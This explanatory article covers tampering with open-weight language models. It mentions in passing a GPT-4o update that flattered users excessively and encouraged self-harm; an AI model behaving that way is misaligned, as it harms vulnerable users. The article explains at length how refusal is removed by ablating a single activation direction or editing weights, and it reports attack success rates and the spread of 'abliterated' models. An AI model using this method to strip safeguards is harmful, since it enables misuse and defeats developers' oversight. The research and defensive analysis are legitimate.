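# Tampering with compact features in open-weight language models, and redundancy as a defense

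## What makes a feature compact, and what tampering means

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets by training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Tampering means changing a released model's weights, or the internal activations that the weights produce as the model runs, so that it behaves in ways its developer trained against. Much of the research on tampering concerns refusal, the trained habit of declining harmful requests. Similar edits can change a fact in a model's answers or insert a trojan, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

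Some behaviors, called compact features, depend on a small part of a model. Anyone who finds that part can remove or alter the behavior with a small edit. One possible defense is redundancy, which means training a model to have several mechanisms that can each produce a refusal alone, so that it still refuses after losing some of them. Whether redundancy makes tampering harder is still an open question, and the answer depends on what exactly is small about the feature.

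### The residual stream and its directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between tokens; feed-forward layers work on each token separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described how the layers communicate. Each one takes its input from a running vector by multiplying it by a matrix, computes something, and adds its result back into the same running vector. They call that vector the residual stream. After L layers, the stream for one token is a plain sum:

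h = (initial token vector) + (output of layer 1) + … + (output of layer L)

A layer "reads from" and "writes to" the stream by matrix multiplication. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer subtracts it. The layers have no other channel, so if someone tampers with the model by deleting a piece of information from the stream at one point, every later layer must do without it unless one of them recomputes it.

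The individual coordinates of the stream have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that if one rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that touches it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. So a concept may lie along a direction, a unit vector r that mixes many coordinates, and there is little reason to expect it to sit in a single one. The dot product r·h measures how far an activation h extends along r, and subtracting (r·h)r from h removes that component and leaves the rest unchanged. Steering, in the notation of *Constitutional adapters* (2026), instead adds a fixed vector v to the stream with strength α, so that h becomes h + αv.

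The idea that models store concepts this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. An early hint came from word vectors, where the difference between "king" and "queen" roughly equals the difference between "man" and "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form is false, because several models represent the days of the week as a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak form has plenty of support, and Lee and colleagues list refusal as linear in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B. But evidence that one feature is linear in one model does not establish that other features are, or that the same feature is linear in other models. Whether a feature appears linear can even depend on how a researcher words it.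 In a network trained on the board game Othello, a linear test for "white piece or black piece" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while a test for "my piece or your piece" reached 99%.

A linear feature may also need more than one dimension. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, stress that "linear" covers subspaces of any size, and that a direction that detects a concept is a different mathematical object from one that shifts it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, make a related distinction precise. They write an activation as a sum

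h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and aᵢ is the vector that represents it. To recover zᵢ linearly, a later layer takes the dot product of h with a probe vector bᵢ, and bᵢ need not equal aᵢ. It only has to be nearly perpendicular to the vectors of the other features. If at most k features are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough for m features, so a stream can hold far more features than it has dimensions.

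With more features than dimensions, the vectors aᵢ cannot all be perpendicular, so an attacker who deletes one direction will usually weaken other features too, depending on how much they overlap with it. If refusal overlaps little with anything useful, an attacker can remove it with almost no damage to the rest of the model.

### How a weight matrix writes, and what rank means

A feed-forward layer ends with a matrix W that turns the layer's internal activations into a vector for the stream. In several open models of seven or eight billion parameters, W has 4,096 rows (the width of the stream) and 14,336 columns (one for each internal neuron). Each column is a vector in the stream, and the layer's output is the sum of these columns, each weighted by its neuron's activation.

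An edit to the layer adds another matrix ΔW of the same shape. The rank of the edit is the number of linearly independent columns in ΔW. At rank one, ΔW has the form uvᵀ, where u is a vector of 4,096 numbers and v is a vector of 14,336. For an input x, the edit adds (v·x)u to the stream. So the edit can only write multiples of u, and v determines which inputs trigger it and how strongly.

The two vectors have 18,432 entries in total. One of these is redundant, since doubling u and halving v gives the same matrix, which leaves 18,431 free numbers. The full matrix has 58,720,256 entries. A rank-one edit therefore has about 0.03% as many free numbers as an unrestricted one, even though it may change every entry.

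Low-rank edits are also common in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new examples. A popular method that takes less compute trains only an adapter. The original W stays fixed, and the model uses W + BA, where B has r columns, A has r rows and r is small. *Constitutional adapters* used r = 4, which would give about 73,700 free numbers for the matrix above.

Weight edits and activation edits are closely related. *Why Steering Works* (2026) treats both as ways of adding a change vector to the model's intermediate representations, and notes that adding a constant steering vector is the same as changing a layer's bias term. Deleting a direction can also be done in the weights. Replacing a weight matrix W with W − r(rᵀW), a rank-one change, stops it from writing anything along the unit vector r.

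### Three senses of compact

Refusal is the behavior with the most evidence, and models learn it after their initial training. That first stage uses large amounts of text and produces a model that only continues text. Developers then train it on instructions paired with good answers, and afterward on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer; direct preference optimization uses such comparisons without a separate scoring model. For harmful requests, the preferred answer is a refusal. This training does not erase what the model knows. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) draws on earlier work to separate recognizing harm from acting on that recognition. A model that has begun to answer harmful requests may still represent them as harmful, so an attacker may only need to break the link between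 recognizing harm and refusing.

A feature can be compact in more than one sense. In terms of activations, it is compact if the behavior depends on one or a few directions in the residual stream. The best-known example is refusal, which a single direction can control.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, scored the weights of two Llama 2 chat models for their importance to safe refusals and, separately, to ordinary tasks. They then isolated the parts that mattered only for refusals, which made up about 3% of the parameters or, by a different method, about 2.5% of the ranks. Removing these parts raised the attack success rate (the share of harmful test requests that the model answers) from 0 to over 90% and left ordinary performance largely intact. But they counted an attack as successful whenever the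 answer lacked stock phrases of refusal, so a useless answer could count. Also, 2.5% of the ranks in a matrix of rank 4,096 is about a hundred, so this was not a rank-one change. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) summarizes later studies that did comparable damage by removing 1–5% of neurons.

In the remaining sense, a feature is compact if a handful of training examples is enough to change the behavior. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open Llama models and OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo. According to a Stanford HAI policy brief on that work (2024), fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, compromised its guardrails. Even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safety training somewhat. Microsoft (2026) reported that training on a single prompt was enough to unalign 15 open models.

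A feature can have one of these properties without the others. If a behavior depends on one direction in the residual stream, but dozens of matrices across every layer write to that direction, the behavior is compact in activations and spread out in weights. Needing few examples doesn't imply a small edit either, since ordinary fine-tuning on ten examples can shift every weight in the model. The clearest evidence comes from a further experiment in which Wei and colleagues froze the safety-critical weights and fine-tuned the rest. Freezing protected the model only against minor changes, which would be surprising if fine-tuning worked by damaging those weights. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may instead build new pathways around the old mechanism. A defense that addresses one kind of compactness may therefore do little about another.

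### What changes when the weights are public

A hosted model has protections outside the model itself. The provider can filter requests and answers, watch accounts for misuse, and repair or withdraw the model. The International AI Safety Report (2025) calls this layering defense in depth, a way to limit the damage when any one safeguard fails.

Most of a model's safeguards disappear with an open release, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. A developer can publish a filter along with the model, but users can leave it out. Nobody can monitor copies that run on private machines, and the developer can't recall them. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do that for its open-weight model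 gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month. Only the safeguards inside the weights remain, and an attacker can edit the weights.

How much this matters in practice is harder to establish. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, made the case for concern in a July 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. The article reports a pilot that graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to requests for help with terrorism. About a third of the answers gave real assistance beyond what an ordinary search would return. This figure mainly measures how well ordinary guardrails work, rather than the effect of tampering, because 25 of the 27 models still had their safety training and each prompt was a single question with no attempt to get around a refusal.

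Only two models in the pilot were stripped versions, which third parties had made and posted on mainstream download sites. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests. This is good evidence that such models exist, are easy to get and refuse very little. The pilot did not measure how hard they were to make, because it did not involve stripping any models. For the cost of removal, CTC Sentinel relies on earlier studies, including one in which less than $200 of fine-tuning cut a 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate to about 1%. Hadley also acknowledges that stripped models can perform measurably worse than the originals.

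### What the attacker wants, and why redundancy might help

Making a model stop refusing is trivial if it doesn't have to stay useful, since replacing its weights with random numbers would do it. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) therefore count a model as successfully tampered only if it complies with more harmful requests while keeping most of its general capabilities. They assume an attacker with full access to weights and activations. A developer can also remove refusals by accident when fine-tuning a model for an innocent purpose, but a deliberate attacker is harder to defend against because they can try many methods and keep the best.

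*Mask2Shield* (Ying, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues for redundancy on the grounds that removal works best when safety is concentrated in a few places. If other parts of the network can also produce a refusal, the attacker has to remove more and is more likely to damage parts the model needs for language and reasoning. On this view, redundancy is a sufficient defense if it ensures that the attacker ends up with a worse model, even if removal is still possible.

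The argument is weak in its use of the word "other", because whether mechanisms count as separate depends on the attack. Suppose training gives a model five separate groups of neurons that can each trigger a refusal, but all five write along the same direction in the residual stream. An attacker who removes neurons has to disable all five groups, while one who deletes the direction disables them all at once. Backup mechanisms help only if the attack doesn't disable them together and removing them damages something the attacker wants to keep.

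Ying and colleagues tested their own version of the idea. During training, they switched off the neurons most associated with safety, so that the model had to learn to refuse without them. They then let the attacker search for safety neurons again in the defended model. Across ten model configurations, attacks succeeded on 80 to 279 of 313 prompts without the defense and on 1 to 44 with it. In one model, removing a tenth of the targeted units produced only invalid text, which is what a defender would want. But the test only covered attacks that remove neurons. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can also delete directions or retrain the model.

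Retraining is harder to defend against. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defense can at best make tampering difficult. We can then compare defenses by the minimum data, computation, skill and loss of model capability required for an attacker to reach a given level of harmful compliance. Redundancy is worth having if it raises that minimum. Blocking one easy attack does not raise it if another equally easy attack still works.

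## Removing refusal with one direction

The best-known low-compute attack on refusal deletes one direction from the residual stream. In early 2024, a small group of researchers was trying to trace refusal to particular neurons and attention heads but had found only a rough outline of the mechanism, so they looked for a direction instead. Their April 2024 blog post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, reported that one direction was enough to turn refusal on and off.

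Arditi, Obeso and colleagues published the full paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in June 2024 and presented it later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They tested 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. These model versions are now several generations old.

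### Finding the direction

The method starts from a list of harmful requests and a list of harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues used 128 requests in each list. The lists contain no answers, so an attacker doesn't need any examples of a model complying with a harmful request.

The researchers ran each model on both lists and recorded the residual stream at the end of each prompt, where the model is about to begin its answer. They averaged the activations for each list and subtracted one average from the other:

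d = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

This vector is the difference in means. Dividing it by its length gives a unit vector r, the refusal direction.

For example, suppose the stream has only three dimensions, and the harmful requests average (7, 1, 1) while the harmless ones average (4, −3, 1). The difference d is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so r = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

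Individual requests differ in length, topic and wording, and most of these differences cancel out in the averages. The remaining difference reflects whatever consistently separates the two lists, which could be refusal, the idea of harm, or some accident of how people wrote the lists. The calculation would produce a direction even for lists of requests about cooking and chemistry, so only an experiment can show whether the model uses the direction to decide whether to refuse.

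Each layer also gives a different d. For each model, Arditi and colleagues compared the candidates on a separate set of requests and kept the one that best controlled refusal with the least effect on other behavior. "A single direction" therefore means one direction per model, which they removed at every layer.

### Turning refusal off and on

If the model refuses because of this direction, removing it should prevent refusal, and adding it should make the model refuse requests it would otherwise answer. Arditi and colleagues tested both predictions.

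They removed the direction with directional ablation, which subtracts (r·x)r from every activation x. For example, if x = (5, 2, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) as above, the component of x along r is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6. Subtracting 4.6r = (2.76, 3.68, 0) from x leaves (2.24, −1.68, 1), whose component along r is 0.6 × 2.24 − 0.8 × 1.68 = 0.

The researchers applied this operation at every layer and every token, then gave the models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They checked the answers for stock refusal phrases and used Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, to label them as safe or unsafe. The models refused nearly every request without the operation, but refusals fell sharply and unsafe answers became common when it was applied. The classifier matters because, as with the pruning experiments of Wei and colleagues, an answer can contain no refusal phrase and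 still be useless.

For the opposite test, the researchers added d to the stream at a single layer while the model processed harmless requests. In the example, adding (3, 4, 0) to the harmless average (4, −3, 1) gives the harmful average, (7, 1, 1). With d added, the models began to refuse ordinary requests. Asked for five books about machine learning, Gemma 7B replied that providing such a list would be unethical and potentially harmful.

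Either test alone would be weaker evidence. Deleting a direction might stop a model from refusing simply by damaging it, and adding a large vector in an arbitrary direction might produce many kinds of strange output. It is much harder to explain away a direction when removing it prevents refusal and adding it produces fluent, on-topic refusals. The experiments in the original blog post are especially convincing because the researchers chose each direction only for how well its removal prevented refusal, yet adding it still caused refusals.

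An attacker could also try to prevent refusal by subtracting d from every activation, but this is cruder than directional ablation because it shifts the activations for harmless requests much more. In the example, it would move the harmless average from (4, −3, 1) to (1, −7, 1), far from where the model's activations normally lie. Directional ablation leaves that average unchanged because its component along r is zero. Harmless requests generally have almost no component along r, which helps explain how ablation can remove refusal and leave ordinary conversation nearly unchanged.

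Arditi and colleagues found a further sign that the direction matters in a different attack, the adversarial suffix, which is a string of apparent gibberish added to a harmful request so that the model will answer it. In Qwen 1.8B, one such suffix lowered the activations' component along the refusal direction, while a random string of the same length did not. Other researchers had developed this attack without knowing about the direction, yet it appears to work partly by suppressing it. Arditi and colleagues studied only one suffix in one small model, however, and other attacks may work differently.

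### Why an edit to the weights does the same thing

Intervening on activations requires special code each time the model runs, whereas changing the weights produces an ordinary model file that anyone can copy and use without that code. Arditi and colleagues showed that the two methods are mathematically equivalent, so an attacker can get the same effect by editing the weights.

The operation P, defined by Px = x − (r·x)r, removes the component of x along r. P is linear, so P(a + b) = Pa + Pb. Since the residual stream is a sum, removing r from the whole stream is the same as removing it from each term before adding them.

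Now consider one of those terms. A layer's output has the form Wa, where a is the layer's internal activation vector and W is the matrix that writes to the stream. Because matrix multiplication is associative, P(Wa) = (PW)a. Instead of correcting the output each time, the attacker can correct the matrix once:

W′ = PW = W − r(rᵀW)

This applies P to each column of W. A column (5, 2, 1) becomes (2.24, −1.68, 1), as in the example above. No column then has a component along r, so no weighted sum of the columns has one either.

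The equivalence holds only if the attacker edits everything that writes to the stream: the matrix that supplies the initial token vectors, the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward layers, and any constant terms they add. The stream then starts with no component along r and never gains one. Each layer receives the same input as it would under directional ablation, so the edited model gives the same output, apart from rounding. An unedited matrix could write the direction back into the stream, where later layers could read it.

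The attack makes a rank-one change to each matrix. Llama 2 70B has 161 of these matrices, counting the attention and feed-forward output matrices in each of its 80 blocks and the matrix of token vectors. The attacker chooses only the vector r, which has 8,192 entries in this model. All 161 changes follow from r and the original weights.

The edit is also cheap. Arditi and colleagues estimated that the computation for a model of 70 billion parameters costs less than $5. Most of that computation is running the model on a few hundred short prompts. The attacker doesn't have to compute gradients (the values used in training to adjust each weight), which takes much more memory than running the model. The estimate covers only computation, and in 2024 an attacker also had to understand the method and write or adapt the code.

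### How often the edited models comply

Arditi and colleagues compared their edit with other attacks by giving edited models 159 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark with its own trained judge. The results depended heavily on the system prompt, the text that a model's operator places before the conversation. The table gives the attack success rate for four of the edited models.

| Edited model | With default system prompt | Without system prompt |
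|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |

The system prompt made almost no difference for Qwen 7B, a gap of seven answers on 159 requests, but it made a very large difference for the Llama 2 models. A researcher who looked only at the first column might conclude that the edit largely fails on Llama 2, although the attack is highly effective in the second column.

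The likely reason is the content of the two default prompts. Llama 2's prompt instructs the model at some length to be safe and to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's is a short line that describes the model as a helpful assistant. The edit removes a trained tendency to refuse, but the model can still follow instructions, so an edited Llama 2 may decline a request in order to follow its system prompt.

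If this explanation is right, written instructions give the model a second way to reach a refusal, which partly survives the loss of the direction. This kind of redundancy offers little protection to an open-weight model, because anyone who can edit the weights can also delete the system prompt. The second column is therefore the relevant one for a deliberate attacker. The first column shows what might happen if someone downloaded an edited copy and kept the original prompt.

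### What the edit costs the model

Arditi and colleagues used four common benchmarks to check whether the edited models had lost capabilities. On three of them, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), ARC (school science), and GSM8K (grade-school math problems), the edited models scored about as well as the originals. The differences were small enough to be statistical noise, except for Qwen 7B and Yi 34B.

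Scores fell consistently on the fourth benchmark, TruthfulQA, which asks questions that tempt people to repeat popular falsehoods. Arditi and colleagues point out that many of these questions concern misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, topics where a chat model might ordinarily refuse or push back. The scores may therefore have fallen partly because the edit removed refusals, as intended. The drop could also mean that the refusal direction overlaps with something the model uses to reject false claims. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations, but in either case the lower scores would probably matter little to an attacker who wants help with a harmful task.

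Later tests found larger side effects in some cases. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared several public tools for making the edit. Abliteration is the popular name for this edit and its variants. Changes in GSM8K scores ranged from a gain of 1.5 percentage points to a loss of 18.8, depending on the model and the tool. Two tools that make the edit in a single pass changed the score by less than 0.3 points on average across three models. An attacker can therefore avoid heavy losses by trying several versions and keeping the best.

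Some changes don't appear on capability benchmarks. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, asked original and edited versions of two models, one from the Gemma 4 family and one from Qwen3, to predict whether Polish stocks would rise or fall. Neither the original nor the edited versions refused any of the 21,600 requests, but the edited versions still predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. The edit also lowered Gemma's stated confidence very slightly and raised Qwen's by about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

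Both edited models came from the same producer and did a single kind of task, so it is hard to say how general the effect is. But the finding contradicts the idea that the edit removes only refusal. It also fits the geometry, since deleting one direction weakens any feature that overlaps with it.

### What the experiments leave open

Arditi and colleagues call the vector a "refusal direction" because of what it does. They make no claim about what it represents, and say it might be harm, danger or something people have no word for. Some evidence suggests that it isn't purely about refusing. In base models, which have had no chat training, they found that harmful and harmless requests already differed along the direction taken from the corresponding chat model. Safety training may therefore have connected an existing distinction to a new behavior.

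Zhao and colleagues (2025), as summarized in *Minionese* (2026), later found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal at different positions in the prompt. An attack can suppress the refusal direction and leave the harmfulness direction in place. This matters little in practice to an attacker, but it may help a defender, because another refusal mechanism could be built on the harmfulness direction that remains.

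The procedure picks one good candidate per model, so the experiments don't establish that there is only one such direction. Arditi and colleagues describe their result as a proof that such a direction exists. Other directions might work as well, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal. The 2024 experiments do show that these models had no effective backup. If a separate mechanism had been able to produce refusals without using r, the models would have continued to refuse after the ablation.

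High compliance rates do not mean that the edited models are competent at causing harm. A judge can tell that a model has attempted a request without knowing whether its instructions would work, and school math scores are weak evidence about, say, the ability to write working malware. The benchmarks show that the edit preserves most of a model's abilities, so the danger depends on what the model could do before the edit.

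### Did the method change the risk of releasing weights?

Arditi and colleagues considered whether to publish their method. They acknowledged that it "marginally lowers the bar" for removing safeguards, but argued that it does not substantially change the risk of releasing weights. They noted that fine-tuning could already undo refusal cheaply, and added in the blog post that base versions of all the models, which have no safety training, were already public.

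Much of this argument holds up. Cutting the cost from the $200 or less that CTC Sentinel cites for fine-tuning to $5 makes no difference to anyone seriously planning an attack. People were also sharing stripped models well before the method appeared. According to *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), the number of new uncensored models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The point about base models is weaker, because a base model needs further training to become a useful assistant.

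The argument was also wrong about demand. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, had reasoned that anyone who wanted a model without safeguards would fine-tune one, and that one such person could supply everyone else. "I was wrong on that one," he wrote in a later review beneath the original post. By then, about 5,000 models on Hugging Face had "abliterated" in their names. Nanda suspects the method spread because it is easier and cheaper than fine-tuning and because other people wrote good software and tutorials for it. He still thinks models without safeguards would have been available without it.

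A survey of Hugging Face supports both parts of that assessment. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models, made by any method between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 repackaged copies. Until November 2025, producers released about 89 originals a month. Then a new tool reduced the edit to a single command, and the average over the next four and a half months was about 338 a month. The large increase came when the skill required fell, a year and a half after the paper, although the computation had been very cheap all along.

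The increase in models did not clearly lead to more use. 10a Labs also found 1,643 public software projects built on uncensored models, and classed 25% of them as explicitly malicious. Growth in these projects picked up in mid-2025, before the new tool existed, and followed changes that made the models easier to install. This suggests that a shortage of uncensored models had not been holding developers back. The counts are approximate because a language model classified the projects and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgments.

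Arditi and his coauthors were probably right about determined attackers, who had other options, but they were less right about everyone else, because the method made it practical for hobbyists to strip refusal from new models in large numbers. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, found that newer releases are not uniformly better at resisting it. Arditi now seems less sure what to think about stripped models, and said "I honestly feel a bit torn" in an interview for Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026).

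The risk has also grown since 2024, when Arditi and colleagues wrote that the risk of misuse from existing models might be fairly low but could grow as models improved. Stokel-Walker reports that in September 2026 Anthropic found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could write working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts, and that in a separate test, with its safeguards removed, it complied with every harmful request. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones, and recommends that developers judge an open model's worst-case risk by testing it after malicious fine-tuning. Removing refusal with one direction costs $5 and needs no training data, so developers who release weights should take that advice literally and expect copies that don't refuse.

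## How many directions refusal uses, and whether newer models resist removal better

Deleting one direction was enough to stop most refusals in the 13 chat models that Arditi and colleagues tested. Researchers have since found many other directions that control refusal, and some argue that the single-direction account is wrong. Part of this dispute comes from confusing how many directions control refusal with how many an attacker has to delete to stop it. A model can contain many refusal directions and still stop refusing when an attacker deletes just one. Tampering is harder the more directions an attacker has to delete, and the evidence on how many are needed varies from model to model.

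### Having many directions and having to remove many

In two invented models, a harmful request produces an activation with a component of 3 along each of two perpendicular directions, and a harmless request produces 0 along both. Model A refuses when the two components add up to more than 4, and Model B refuses when either component is more than 2, so both refuse the harmful request.

Suppose an attacker deletes the first direction, setting its component to 0. In model A, the sum falls from 6 to 3, and the model complies. Model B still refuses because its second component is still 3. Model A therefore has two refusal directions but no redundancy, since deleting either one is enough to make it comply. The attacker has to delete both to make model B comply.

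To find out whether a real model resembles A or B, researchers have to delete the directions separately and together, and count the refusals that remain. Measuring the angle between the directions would not distinguish A from B, because the directions are perpendicular in both. Adding 5 units along either direction would not distinguish them either, because it makes both models refuse a harmless request.

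In 2024, Wei and colleagues counted weights instead of directions and traced refusals in Llama 2 to about 3% of the parameters. They proposed using the sparsity of such regions to measure how brittle a model's safety is. But finding a small critical region shows only that one small removal works, and other small removals may work too.

### Different kinds of refusal share a common part

Models may decline a request because it would help with a crime, because they have no body, or because the question is incomplete. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 categories of refusal like these, in three models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma 2 9B, the similarity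 between categories was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Directions computed from different samples of the same category had similarities of about 0.96 or more, so sampling noise alone doesn't explain the differences between categories.

Yet adding any of the 11 directions raised refusal rates by nearly the same amount. Joad and colleagues built a test set on which the unmodified models refused half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. With any one direction added, Gemma refused at least 92% of both. Rates this close to 100% could hide differences between directions, but the researchers saw similar results at lower strengths. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, Gemma's refusals all cited its own limitations. With the direction for incomplete requests, it mostly replied that it did not understand.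 Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B showed a weaker version of this pattern.

Deletion had much less uniform effects. On a pooled set of requests that the models had originally refused, deleting one category's direction removed between 0% and 14% of Gemma's refusals and between 1% and 74% of Qwen's. Deleting a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories removed 70% to 87%, depending on the model. The narrower directions were poor estimates of one direction, but a researcher who had tried only those might have concluded that removing refusal requires many deletions.

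To find the source of this overlap, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break an activation down into a small number of active features. They found a core set of features shared across categories and a larger set tied to particular topics or styles of refusal. The 11 directions appear to be different mixtures of these features.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, address the dispute by counting the directions needed to both cause and prevent refusal reliably, beyond which adding more brings little improvement. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction was enough in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. In the Qwen model, three ways of computing the direction all worked, which fits the pattern of model A.

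Deleting the safety direction had little effect, however, when Wang and colleagues instructed the models to refuse everything, even questions about physics. When they deleted five directions computed from general refusals, Llama kept refusing and Qwen's answers became incoherent. Following an instruction to refuse therefore seems to use a different mechanism from refusing because of safety training. This would help explain why the default system prompt preserved so many refusals in the edited Llama 2 models.

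### Refusal cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. They looked for vectors that met three conditions: deleting the vector makes the model answer harmful requests, adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, and deleting it leaves answers to harmless requests nearly unchanged. They then looked for whole regions of such vectors, which they call concept cones. A cone consists of every combination

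r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the vectors bᵢ are perpendicular to one another and no λᵢ is negative. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Performance was uneven, and the weakest directions in a cone got worse as its dimension increased. Larger Qwen models supported higher-dimensional cones, possibly because a wider residual stream has room for more distinct directions.

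A cone of two or more dimensions contains infinitely many refusal directions, but the search selects for directions that each remove refusal when deleted alone. The cone therefore does not make removal harder, and it may help an attacker, who can choose the direction whose deletion does the least damage to the model. Deleting directions found by gradient descent lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40% less, on average, than deleting the difference-in-means direction.

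Wollschläger and colleagues also asked whether any of these directions belong to separate mechanisms. When they deleted one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers, because those layers compute their outputs from what remains in the residual stream. Since perpendicular directions can still affect each other, they used a stricter test that counts two directions as independent only if deleting either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer.

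Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that approximately met this test. Each further direction was less effective when deleted alone, but in Gemma 2 2B, deleting more of them together steadily raised the attack success rate. This is some evidence for the kind of redundancy in model B. Even so, it took deleting four of these directions to beat deleting the ordinary difference-in-means direction, so an attacker would have gained little from knowing about them. The researchers caution that they trained all the directions toward the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

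### Qwen3 models that keep refusing

The best evidence that removing refusal from some models requires deleting several directions comes from Qwen3, a family of models that write out their reasoning before answering. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) trained a classifier to separate activations on harmful requests from those on harmless ones, then found the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest. Winninger removed the top one, three or five of these directions from the weights and measured how often the models gave harmful answers.

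| Model | Unedited | One direction | Three directions | Five directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Deleting one direction was enough to pass 50% in the two smaller models, while the 8B model needed at least three. Deleting up to ten random directions from the 8B and 14B models did not change their refusal rates, so general damage to the model does not explain this result.

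The additional directions may not represent separate refusal mechanisms. When Winninger added the directions to activations on harmless requests, only the first clearly caused refusal. The second soon made the model produce nonsense, and the others had almost no effect. Winninger does not know whether the cause was an error in the implementation or a misunderstanding of the geometry. The first direction may also have been an imprecise estimate, and the later deletions may have removed what it missed.

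The number three also depends on the method used to find the directions. Deleting five directions from Qwen3 8B raised the success rate to only 34% with one alternative method and 37% with another. The 14B model might need more than five deletions, or all of these methods might have missed the directions that refusal depends on.

### Variation across 24 models

*Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, July 2026) conflicts with Winninger's result for Qwen3 8B. The researchers work at the security company Cracken AI, which wanted a model that would help with authorized hacking. They applied one standard recipe to 24 open-weight models from ten developers, ranging from 0.6 billion to about a trillion parameters. The recipe edited fewer than half of the layers and deleted one direction from each. Refusals fell by 38.9 percentage points in Qwen3 8B, one of the larger drops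 in the study, but by only 1.4 points in Qwen3 14B.

The two studies agree that the 14B model is hard to edit but disagree about the 8B model, perhaps partly because they scored answers differently. Hadetskyi and colleagues looked for stock refusal phrases, while Winninger counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained harmful information. A useless answer without those phrases could therefore count as a success only in the first study. The studies also used different requests to compute their directions, which may have contributed to the disagreement.

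Model size poorly predicted how well the recipe worked. Kimi K2, with about a trillion parameters, lost 22.8 points of refusal, while Mistral Large, with 123 billion, lost none. Hadetskyi and colleagues found that the safety training method was the best predictor. Models trained with direct preference optimization typically lost about 30 points, and those trained with group relative policy optimization, a form of reinforcement learning, typically lost 5 to 8. But every model in the second group belonged to the Qwen3 family, so the study cannot separate the effect of the training method from that of everything else Qwen3's developer did. The study also lists the same method for Qwen3 8B and 14B, even though they had opposite results.

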